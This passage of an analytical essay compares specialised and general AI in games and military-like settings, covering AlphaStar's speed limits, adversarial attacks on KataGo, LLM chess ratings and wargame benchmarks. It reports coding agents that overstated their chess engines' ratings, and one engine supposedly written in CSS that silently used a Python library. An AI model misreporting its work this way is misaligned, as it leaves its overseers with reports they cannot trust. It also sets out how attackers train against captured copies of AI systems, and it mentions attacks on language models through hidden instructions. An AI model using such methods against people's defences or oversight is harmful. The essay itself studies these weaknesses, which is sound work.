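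*AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the program's developers, describes the game. Each of two players starts with a base and a dozen workers, who gather resources to pay for buildings, research and an army. A player loses when all their buildings are destroyed. Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. They see only the ground near their own forces, so they must send scouts to learn what the opponent is building. Both players act at the same time, and a good player may issue hundreds of commands a minute.

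StarCraft II resembles war in that players have incomplete information, manage an economy and command many units at once. Unlike in war, both players start with equal forces and know the rules, and a program can practise the game millions of times.

Speed can change which skills a game tests. In Choi's chess example, a program with unlimited time can win by brute-force search, while one with a microsecond per move has almost no time to plan. In StarCraft, very fast control of individual units, which players call "micro", can make up for a poor plan or a smaller army.

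### The matches announced in January 2019

AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. TLO usually played Zerg but had to play Protoss, the only race AlphaStar had learned. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind concluded that it had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

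Average speeds, however, don't show how fast each player acted in battle. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined recordings of the games in five-second slices. In the second game against MaNa, the human had the higher peak, at 615 actions a minute to AlphaStar's 495. But MaNa reached that peak early in the game, by switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the fight that probably decided the game. Professionals in 15 other matches typically peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 in combat in every game it won against MaNa, and it made no stray clicks.

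A critique by Aleksi Pietikäinen, summarised in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, gave a higher figure of more than 1,000 actions per minute over five-second periods. The counts differ partly because the game's own counter can record one command several times. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher, suggested that AlphaStar's heavy use of one unit, the Stalker, might work only for a player with superhuman control. MaNa also thought AlphaStar had won the games through its handling of units.

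AlphaStar also had the advantage of receiving details of every visible unit at once, whereas a human sees one screenful of the map in detail and must move the camera to see more. AlphaStar could therefore direct fights in several places without losing track of any of them.

### The limits on the later version

DeepMind then built a version with tighter limits. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) describes this version. Several other things changed at the same time as the limits.

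| | January version | *Nature* version |
|---|---|---|
| Most actions in five seconds | 50 | 22 |
| View | Every visible unit in detail | One screenful in detail, plus an overview map |
| Delay | 350 milliseconds on average | 110 milliseconds, plus waits between looks averaging 370 |
| Task | Protoss against Protoss, one map | All three races, four maps |
| Training | 14 days | 44 days |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Anonymous online players |
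| Record | 10 wins, no losses | 61 wins, 29 losses |

Twenty-two actions in five seconds is 264 a minute. According to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement (2019), the game's counter may record one of these actions as three, because it can combine choosing units, giving an order and picking a target. Moving the camera also uses up an action. The Protoss agent averaged 187 effective actions a minute (excluding redundant clicks) in its online games, against 165 for human players. Its highest rate was 587, against 1,814 for the humans.

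AlphaStar's response time depends on when an event falls between its looks at the game. If an enemy appears just before a look, AlphaStar can respond in 110 milliseconds, faster than a person could, but it won't detect an enemy that appears just afterwards until the next look. If looks were evenly spaced 370 milliseconds apart, the average response would take 110 + 370/2, or 295 milliseconds, which is close to a human's. The real average must be longer, because the program sometimes waited several seconds before looking again.

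AlphaStar still had some advantages with its speed capped. It never misclicked, and it received as data some facts that a person must remember or infer, such as how soon an enemy unit could fire again. TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits, judged its control excellent but within what a human could theoretically achieve.

DeepMind tested one agent for each race on the public server, in 30 games each. The Protoss agent won 25, and the Terran and Zerg agents won 18 each. Their ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 placed them above 99.8 percent of about 90,000 ranked European players and in Grandmaster, the top league. An expert quoted by Garisto (2019) said AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". Days later, spectators at a games convention reported that AlphaStar won four of five informal games against Serral, one of the world's best players, but Serral could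 not use his own equipment or set up his usual keyboard shortcuts.

### How much came from speed

The ratings allow a rough estimate. On this scale, a player rated d points above an opponent wins with probability

P = Φ(d / 568)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Equal players each win half their games, and a lead of 568 points gives an 84 percent chance.

DeepMind's internal estimate of the rating of the January agents, which beat MaNa, was close to 7,000. The later Protoss agent, whose speed and view were limited, was rated about 725 points lower, so the January version would be expected to win about 90 percent of games between the two. Training under those limits had still raised the Protoss rating by 2,668 points, from the 3,607 of a version trained only to imitate recorded human games. If speed and the wider view explained the whole 725-point gap, they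 would account for about a fifth of the January version's lead over the imitator. Learning that worked at roughly human speed would account for the rest.

This is far from a clean experiment. The later version trained for longer, which should have made it stronger, but it also had more races and maps to master. The 7,000 rating came from DeepMind's own leaderboard rather than games on the public server. Under its limits, the program learned precise control of units as well as judgement. A few hundred rating points also make a large difference at the top. TLO's rating was about 6,334, so the formula gives the later Protoss agent a 46 percent chance of winning each game against him, the Terran agent 31 percent and the Zerg agent 19 percent.

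Vinyals and colleagues also tested the effect of the action limit on its own. In one experiment, the imitation-trained program played against itself under different limits, which kept its skill fixed. The limit used in the online games did not affect its results. But this program had learned to act at a human pace, so it probably had little use for extra actions.

In another experiment, agents trained from the start under different limits. The researchers compared them by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. In their version, an agent rated d points below its opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(d/400)). Chess ratings use 10 in place of e, so the same difference predicts a more lopsided result.

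| Action limit, compared with the online games | Elo rating | Expected score against the agent with the normal limit |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1,145 | 27% |
| One quarter | 1,419 | 42% |
| One half | 1,536 | 50% |
| Normal | 1,540 | 50% |
| Double | 1,411 | 42% |
| None | 1,392 | 41% |

Halving the limit on the agent's speed barely affected its performance. An agent restricted to a tenth of the limit, about one action every 2.3 seconds, still had a 27 percent chance of winning. Playing well therefore seems to require a certain minimum speed, above which the choice of actions matters more than their number.

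The fall at higher limits is odd, since an agent allowed more actions need not use them. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that these agents spent their training perfecting micro instead of exploring different strategies. If so, the fall reflects how the agents learned and doesn't mean speed is harmful in a fight. The training runs were also short and covered only Protoss against Protoss on one map, so a fully trained agent without limits might well be stronger.

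Restricting vision had a clearer effect. Imitation-trained agents that could see everything won 96 percent of games against the game's strongest standard built-in opponent. Those that had to move a camera won 87 percent, so they failed to win about three times as often. As in long-range air combat, seeing more may matter more than acting faster.

The program's judgement also depended heavily on human examples. DeepMind first trained it on 971,000 recorded games. In short training runs, an agent with no human data reached an Elo rating of only 149, well below the 418 of the game's very easy built-in opponent. Armies have no comparable archive of wars fought under the same rules, least of all for weapons nobody has used yet.

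### Opponents who found the gaps

MaNa beat one version of AlphaStar in an exhibition game in January 2019. This prototype had to use the in-game camera and had trained for only seven days. MaNa kept flying a transport with a few powerful units to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar brought its whole army home, and MaNa withdrew the transport. AlphaStar never built the fighter aircraft that could have shot the transport down. While its army walked back and forth, MaNa built a force suited to defeating it.

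MaNa won by making this agent repeat the same obvious mistake, which is not how professionals usually win. Korzekwa thought the camera and the short training were the most likely reasons for the defeat, but could not rule out that the earlier agents had similar flaws that MaNa had not yet discovered.

AlphaStar made similar mistakes when it played online. Players who suspected they had met it shared recordings in which it trapped its own units behind its buildings, crowded them into a bottleneck or stuck with a failing plan. One of them, a Dutch player known as Lowko, won his game and recognised the program only afterwards, from the recording. MaNa said in October that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

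The online record may understate this problem. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it and plan against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test how well it would hold up against people who played it repeatedly. An army that used the same program for months would face such opponents.

DeepMind had tried to find the gaps first. A program that trains only against itself can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, learning to beat its latest strategy while forgetting how to beat an older one. DeepMind therefore trained 12 agents together in a league, as Heron later did with its dogfighting agents. Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat all the others. Three "main exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that no agent in the league could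 beat.

When a main exploiter beat the main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or ran out of time, the league stored a frozen copy of it as a future opponent. The exploiter then went back to its imitation-trained starting point and searched again. Main agents spent half their games on stored opponents, meeting the difficult ones most often. If x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the opponent's weight in the draw is

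(1 − x)^p

where a larger p concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and there are three opponents, which the agent beats 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays the hardest one in 71 percent of these games and the easiest in about 1 percent.

In the short training runs, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points was far larger than any gain from raising the action limit above a quarter of its normal level. AlphaStar therefore improved more from practice against opponents trained to find weaknesses than from extra speed. However, exploiters find only the weaknesses they search for, and people still found others. Researchers later used the same method to train attackers against Go programs.

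### A slower commander for fast fighters

AlphaStar could not learn from its opponents during a match, because its training was over. A language model that reads the situation and changes the tactics might provide some of that flexibility. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (Nair and Karim, 2026) tests this idea in a simple combat game. Five fighters shared one small trained program that controlled their movements. Every five seconds, Mistral 7B, a language model small enough to run on a local computer, chose one of four tactics for them.

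The model's help raised the squad's win rate from 11 to 24 percent against an opponent that changed its tactics during the fight. The squad also won more often against an opponent that tried to escape, but did worse against an aggressive one. The model ordered the fighters to surround the enemy in 83.8 percent of its 2,430 choices, whichever opponent they faced.

The interval between orders was always five seconds, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a faster commander would help. But a model that nearly always gives the same order would gain little from giving it more often. A larger model might choose better tactics, and it could spend several seconds on each choice while the trained program did the fighting.

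## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

AlphaStar's opponents found its blind spots by chance, or by repeating whatever seemed to work. In 2022, researchers from MIT, the University of California, Berkeley, and the research group FAR AI trained a program to look for such blind spots in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The new program learned to beat KataGo almost every time, although amateurs could beat the new program. Both programs are specialised, so their games test how dependable a narrow AI is against an opponent trained to exploit it, but they don't directly test general intelligence.

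In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. Go should suit a machine much better than combat, because both players see everything, the rules never change, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass.

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, KataGo searches ahead, trying promising moves and replies and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. A "visit" is roughly one position examined in this search. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

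### Training against a frozen opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict each reply. It began by playing at random and would have lost every game to the full program, so the team started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

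The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo's. The team then added a hand-written rule to KataGo against early passing, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Training a new attacker against the corrected program took 2,223 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day). That was 10 to 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, depending on the estimate. This attacker found the "cyclic" trick, which starts with letting KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones join into a ring. The attacker then fills in the points around the ring and captures all of it. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group inside first,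 as an amateur would. But its network usually puts its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout. In the last row, KataGo examined more than 16,000 times as many positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, and still lost 36 of 50 games. The extra search did not make up for a mistake in how the program judged positions.

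Human amateurs beat the attacker easily. An Elo rating gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent a case where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. KataGo's rating correctly predicts that it will easily beat a professional, but is no use for predicting how it will do against the attacker.

### A human learns the trick

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, was one level below the top amateur rank, according to VICE's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He studied the attacker's games, then played without computer help against a KataGo bot that was the strongest on a popular Go server. *Human games*, the project's collection of his games, records 14 wins out of 15. He lost the other game despite capturing the ring, because the bot had enough points elsewhere.

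Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone head start and extra time in his July 2026 match against KataGo, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). He lost the first game and won the next two.

羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, describes a win by conventional play. Shin chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. His two-stone handicap was worth about 17 points, and he won by 4.5. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, which overlooks Pelrine's earlier win. An amateur using the trick won while giving KataGo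 a far larger handicap than Shin, the world's best player, received. The matches used different versions and settings, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the trick helps.

Pelrine also used his method to beat Leela Zero, a separate Go program, when it was using 100,000 visits per move, and other people have used the method against several more programs. The attacking program did much worse against opponents it had not trained on, winning 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine understood why the method worked and could adjust it to a new opponent. This is some of the best evidence for the value of general intelligence.

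### Average strength and worst-case strength

Average strength is how well a system does across the situations it usually meets. Worst-case strength is how well it does in the situation an opponent would most like to create. Suppose KataGo loses every game in which the ring trick occurs and wins a share w of the others. If the trick occurs in a share f of games, KataGo's overall win rate is

W = (1 − f) × w

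Against ordinary opponents, the trick might occur in 0.1 percent of games and KataGo might win 99 percent of the rest, which gives a win rate of 98.9 percent. A tester who played 1,000 such games would see about one strange defeat and might ignore it. Against an opponent that can bring about the trick in 97 percent of games but is otherwise hopeless, the same program wins only 3 percent. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) points out that such positions are rare in human games, but a simple strategy produces them reliably.

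Wu's explanation, in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, is that the network learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe. It seems to add up the empty points next to a group by passing information from stone to stone. He estimated that such a method would work in more than 99.9 percent of cases. When the stones form a ring, however, the information can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same points more than once. Self-play does little to correct the error because both players are copies of the same program, and if both judge a ring to be safe, neither has a reason to attack it.

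KataGo also makes mistakes unrelated to rings. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested it against a program that calculates perfect play, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8 percent of the matches. A system far better than any human can still be far from perfect, so an attacker has plenty of mistakes to look for.

### Why more search helped only partly

Search relies on the same network that misjudges the ring. The network guides which moves the search examines, so the search may barely explore the move that would save the group. The network also evaluates the position at the end of each line, so a line that stops before the capture is still scored as a win. KataGo corrects the error only when its search reaches the capture, or gets close enough for the network to recognise it.

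Looking further ahead quickly becomes expensive. If a program examines three moves at every turn, looking d turns ahead takes about 3^d visits, so N visits reach a depth of

d = log₃(N)

That is a depth of about 7.6 turns for 4,096 visits and 14.7 for 10 million, so over 2,400 times as many visits less than doubles the depth. KataGo searches promising lines more deeply than others, so the real figures differ, but an attacker can still set up the capture so early that KataGo doesn't search far enough ahead to see it.

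More search is a very effective defence when the danger is fewer moves away. A later attack on a specially trained version of KataGo won 81 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. Extra search did not help the attackers. Wang and colleagues found that their attacker did best with 128 to 600 visits, presumably because it relied on a known flaw rather than on reading further ahead.

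### Attempts at repair

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

Wu's own defence took the fewest resources. From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions where a ring was already forming. This soon stopped the original attacker, but retrained attackers won again with slightly different rings. Another attacker used a new trick without a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating positions then barred KataGo from recapturing. This attacker won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, although KataGo's network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

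The team also tried a defence that alternated between attack and repair for nine rounds, much as DeepMind had used exploiters to strengthen AlphaStar. This added about 6,600 GPU-days to the 21,700 already used for KataGo. The repaired program could beat all the earlier attackers, but it was weaker on average, losing 66 percent of its games against the unrepaired version. A newly trained attacker still found a ring that beat it.

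KataGo's network combined information from neighbouring points, which might have explained the shortcut. The team therefore trained a vision transformer from scratch for 563 GPU-days, because this kind of network can relate distant parts of the board directly. It was weaker than KataGo but reached the level of top humans with enough search. It had the same vulnerability, which suggests that the cause lies in self-play or in neural networks more generally.

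| Program attacked | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the program's | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo after 5 months of ring positions | 13% | 47% | Not tested |
| KataGo after 1 year | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo after 1.4 years | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | Not reported | 78% |

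The last attacker took more compute to train than its target because most of its training came from the original attack on KataGo. Adapting it took only about 410 GPU-days.

Tseng and colleagues also asked whether a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment, could reliably do better than the program. Every defended version failed this test. However, stopping any one known attack took relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. A defender could therefore make many repairs, but each one comes after the attacker has found a new attack.

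Later work has made the ring attack harder but has not shown that the problem is solved. *ResTNet* (2024) combined a transformer with KataGo's older kind of network and greatly reduced the original attacker's success rate, which had averaged 70 percent. An attacker trained against the new design would be a harder test. KataGo has since moved to transformers, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports much stronger play with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is evidence of better average strength, but nobody seems to have published a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers.

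Even a long run of failed attacks would not prove that a Go program has no weaknesses. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a failed attack may only mean that the search missed a weakness. Testing can prove that a system is vulnerable, but it can rule out vulnerabilities only if it covers every possible case. Engineers can test every case for an air-defence rule with four yes-or-no conditions, but not for Go, which has about 10^172 positions.

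### How often war allows rehearsal

The attackers could run a copy of KataGo and play a very large number of trial games against it, and the program stayed the same throughout. They could also create the position they wanted, because a stone always goes where the player puts it. Attackers in war seldom have all of these advantages at once.

Armies sometimes obtain enemy weapons. In 1958 an American Sidewinder missile lodged in a Chinese fighter without exploding, and Soviet engineers copied it. Stolen software would be even more useful, because an attacker could run it on thousands of computers. Access to a similar system may also be enough, since the ring trick worked on programs Pelrine had never practised against.

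Trials against a military system are harder to run than games of Go. FAR AI's program played over a million games. If each test against a captured radar took ten minutes, a million tests would take 19 years, so an attacker would need to run the weapon's software in a simulator. The simulator would also have to reproduce the radar's noise, the weather and the other side's crews well enough for the trick to work outside it. An attacker could also learn by probing a real defence repeatedly with cheap drones, but each flight reveals little and may alert the defender.

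Stable behaviour is the easiest condition to meet. Certified air-defence software may stay in service unchanged for months, because every change requires new tests. This makes the system more dependable in the conditions it was tested in and also gives an enemy time to study it. Suppose an attacker needs A days to find a new trick, and the defender then needs D days to notice it, retrain the software and approve the new version. If this keeps repeating, the share of time during which the attacker has a working trick is

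D / (A + D)

If A is 60 days and D is 6, the defence is vulnerable 9 percent of the time. If testing and approval raise D to 180 days, it is vulnerable 75 percent of the time. The calculation assumes the attacker always finds another trick and uses it at once. A patient attacker might save a trick for an important battle, when one success could matter more than months of reliable defence.

A general-purpose AI could do much of this work faster than people, by writing the simulator, training the attacker and working out how to use the trick against a different weapon. The KataGo case supports the idea that a superior general intelligence with time and access could defeat a strong specialised system without being better at that system's task. But the researchers beat KataGo with human intelligence and modest computing power, so human armies could do the same to their enemies' systems.

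### When the general system is the target

The same weakness could help people fighting a general intelligence. KataGo was far better than the best humans at Go by any ordinary measure, yet it made mistakes that amateurs would not. A superintelligence that is far better than humans on average could still have blind spots like these. Building one that is better in every situation an enemy could create is much harder, and nobody has managed that even for Go.

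Other learned systems have similar problems. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs trained by self-play on poker and other games by removing some of their moves. An attacker that chose which moves to remove did 2.2 times as much harm as random removal in a small poker game and 4.8 times as much in a larger one. Further training did not help the programs recover. An enemy could do something similar by jamming a link or destroying a bridge when it mattered most.

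General-purpose models also face attackers that adapt. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a trained attacker that switched to new kinds of attack as the language models it faced learned to resist the old ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests ways to protect AI agents from malicious instructions hidden in the text they read, found that the strongest defences restricted where an agent could get the information it acted on, rather than trying to recognise text that contained such instructions. The Go tricks fit this pattern, since a fixed rule ended the passing trick at once, while training never fully removed the ring trick.

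Unlike KataGo, which could not learn during a game, a general intelligence might notice that it was losing in a strange way, work out why, and change its behaviour before the next attack. Its enemies would also find it hard to rehearse against it if they could not obtain a copy. But if a superintelligence ran as hundreds of millions of identical copies, as Karnofsky imagines, they would all have the same blind spots, and an enemy that captured one could use it to practise beating the rest. It would be safer to keep the main system on guarded computers and send out small specialised programs, replacing each one when an enemy learned to beat it.

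## General-purpose models against specialised programs

The Go and StarCraft II programs were all specialised. Chess allows a comparison with general-purpose models, because anyone can make a large language model play and rate it beside a chess program. The comparison heavily favours the chess program, because programmers have worked on chess since the 1950s, while a language model picks up the game from its general training.

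### Chess ratings

Stockfish, a free chess program, is far stronger than any human. CCRL (2026), a group that plays chess programs against one another, rated it 3792 at fast games in May. Google launched Game Arena, a platform where language models play each other, in August 2025. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* acknowledged at the time that programs like Stockfish "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". OpenAI's o3 won Game Arena's first tournament. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* estimated o3's rating at 1686 on the human scale, and noted that a program needs about 3000 to enter the leading championship for chess programs.

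Two publications from July 2026 also reported poor chess results for language models. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) ran more than 800 games with 13 models. None beat Maia-1100, a program trained to play like a human amateur, and some lost to a program that moved at random. *ChessBench* (2026), an analysis that Anthropic's model Claude wrote from a benchmark's published scores, gives the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a rating of only 1149.

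The newest models do much better. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an unofficial ranking, includes models released in November 2026. It uses the scale of the chess site Lichess, where players of this strength tend to be rated higher than they are officially. The table shows each language model at its best-rated setting, along with three entries for comparison that are either fixed reference points or older models.

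| Player | Rating | 95 percent range | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eubos (chess program) | 2357 | Fixed | 64 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| Maia-1900 (imitates human players) | 1816 | Fixed | 262 | 100% |
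| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 1072 | 882–1261 | 62 | 99.7% |

Eleven or thirteen games are too few for a firm rating, and GPT-6.2 Astra has no rating there yet. Still, the best general models now play about as well as a strong club player. GPT-6 Astra is rated more than 900 points higher than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released nine months earlier. But progress has been uneven. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a small OpenAI model from 2023, is rated 1643, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026.

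Gemini 4 Carbon's rating is still 1,549 points below Stockfish's, so by the Elo formula it would expect to score one point in about 7,500 games. The two rating scales may not be comparable, because CCRL rates programs against programs while Lichess rates people against people. If this mismatch exaggerates the gap by 500 points, Gemini would still score only one point in about 420 games.

### Why a small program plays better

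Stockfish stores the board as exact data and uses a short routine to list every legal move. It then looks many moves ahead, examining millions of positions a second and scoring them with a small neural network.

A language model usually receives the position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row. From this it must work out which squares are empty, which pieces are in the way, and how each move it considers would change the board. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* explains that language models, much like people, narrow the choice through pattern recognition and a kind of intuition rather than brute-force calculation. Game Arena also withholds the list of legal moves. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model gets four attempts at a legal move, with no hint about what was wrong, and loses the game if all four fail. In the paper's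 games between leading models of early 2026, the players were roughly level in the opening, and gaps between them appeared in the middle game.

*ChessBench* attributes the weak play to models losing track of the board. Its main evidence is that Claude Opus made legal moves 8 percent of the time unaided and 73 percent of the time when given a list of legal moves. Losing track was clearly a serious problem for that model, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because more than a quarter of its moves were illegal even with the list, and copying from a list doesn't require tracking the board. GPT-5.4 had the best score for following the rules but was rated 120 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

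The newest models seldom make illegal moves. If GPT-6 Astra's first attempt at a move is legal 99.5 percent of the time, it has an 18 percent chance of at least one illegal attempt in a 40-move game (1 − 0.995^40). A test that ends the game at the first illegal attempt will rate a model lower than chessbenchllm, which allows one retry. This may partly explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro has a rating of 1149 on one test and 2178 on the other. But a model that almost always moves legally and still trails Stockfish by 1,500 points must be choosing worse moves.

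Chess puzzles support this. Each puzzle in Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a single position with one best move, so the model has no earlier moves to lose track of. In December 2025 the best model solved fewer than 40 percent of the puzzles. Epoch AI also tested five human players on a sample of the puzzles, and two of them solved 75 percent.

A language model can also be a specialist. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, joined a general language model with about 3 billion weights to a chess network with 240 million. The chess network already plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching ahead. Extra connections let the language model use the network's internal representation of the board instead of relying on text. The combined model, QUEEN, reached an estimated rating of 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster on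 Lichess. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, though both are about a thousand times larger. With a lead of 496 rating points, QUEEN should score about 95 percent in games against Gemini.

General models are also expensive to run. On chessbenchllm, a game by GPT-6 Astra costs at least $1.58, or about 4 cents a move over 40 moves. At 4 cents a decision, making one decision a second for each of 10,000 drones would cost $1.44 million an hour. GPT-6 Astra also plays without a fixed time limit, whereas Stockfish earned its CCRL rating with two minutes for the whole game plus a second for each move, or about four seconds a move over 40 moves.

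Chess is an unusually hard test for a general model because the specialised programs are so good. A general model's breadth is much more useful in a game for which nobody has built such a program. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules a player must discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model turned what it saw into compact logical rules and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. The model scored 62.7 percent with the standard supporting software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. The chess program Stockfish could not play any of these games. An army facing an unfamiliar weapon similarly has no specialised program to rely on until someone builds one to counter it.

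### Military simulations

Wargames are closer to the question, but there is less evidence from them, and it is older. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *WGSR-Bench*, built an agent to play on MiaoSuan, a Chinese wargaming platform with over 400,000 recorded games. A language model from the Chinese company Zhipu set the agent's objectives, and hand-written rules turned them into plans. The agent played 16 scenarios against the platform's demonstration opponents.

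The agent won about 41 percent of the time on average, ranging from 5 percent in its worst scenario to 65 percent in its two best. It beat the blue opponent 63 percent of the time but the red one only 19 percent, and in six scenarios it never beat red. The two sides may have had unequal forces, so some of this difference could come from the scenarios rather than the quality of play. Results for a human or a rival program playing the same sides would help show how much.

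Yin and colleagues also set written planning problems. GPT-4.1, the best model they tested, scored 60 out of 100, compared with 45 for beginners, 80.7 for experienced players and 92.3 for elite players. The models' accuracy was 60 to 70 percent on plans of 50 to 100 steps and 35 to 40 percent on complete campaigns. This broadly fits Barak and Edelman's argument that intelligence helps less as plans grow longer. But their argument concerns the machine's lead over people, so testing it would require human scores for plans of each length. Much stronger models have also come out since.

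Specialised learning programs have struggled with wargames too. Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, write that in complex combat simulations reinforcement learning "has yet to surpass the performance of human or hard-coded agents". The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the size of the simulation, and a program that learns by trial and error needs to experience many of them. In Black and Darken's own simulation, played on a map of 10 by 10 hexagons with six or nine units on each side, a program that had learned to control every unit directly averaged −603 points against a scripted opponent. The same script averaged about zero against itself.

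The learning program was still improving when its 10 million training steps ran out, so the result reflects the small amount of computing used as much as the method. AlphaStar mastered a far more complicated game, but it learned from 971,000 human games.

### Models that write the specialist

A general system can use a specialised program instead of competing with it. Stockfish's code is free, so a language model with access to outside software could run Stockfish and play chess exactly as well. Game Arena forbids such tools, so it tests the model's own play fairly but is a poor guide to what the model could achieve in a war. Nobody publishes the code of a missile's guidance system, so a specialised military program's lead over a general system depends partly on secrecy.

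Writing a strong program from scratch is harder than copying one. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote programs that competed in games such as poker and simulated robot combat, and revised them between rounds. The best models of the time lost every round against programs written by expert human programmers.

AI coding agents did better with chess in 2026. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes how agents built working chess engines in many programming languages. The best engines, written in fast languages, reached ratings of 1900 to 2100. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released in February and March 2026, have ratings below 1200 on chessbenchllm when they choose the moves themselves. The rating scales differ, but a model of that generation could probably write an engine that plays better than the model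 does. The engine also takes very little computing power to run. It would still be about 1,700 points weaker than Stockfish, which people have improved for many years.

The agents tested their chess engines without being asked, but most overestimated the ratings by 200 to 1,100 points. An agent that rates its engine 400 points too high will expect it to score 91 percent against an opponent that is actually its equal. In chess, a few hundred games against outside opponents will correct such an error, but a military program may not meet a realistic outside opponent until the first battle. One engine, supposedly written in CSS, a language for styling web pages, silently relied on an existing Python chess library. Testers therefore have to check what a program contains as well as how it performs.

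A general model can also help train a specialist. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the explained examples from which QUEEN first learned to analyse positions. QUEEN then examined the positions after its most promising moves, combined the results into a better explanation, and learned to produce that explanation directly. Over seven versions its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, so GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to a specialist 626 points stronger than itself. But people designed this process, and both Stockfish and the ready-made chess network supplied chess knowledge that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked. Developers training an AI for a new kind of weapon would have no equivalent of Stockfish to check its answers.

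### A slow planner above fast controllers

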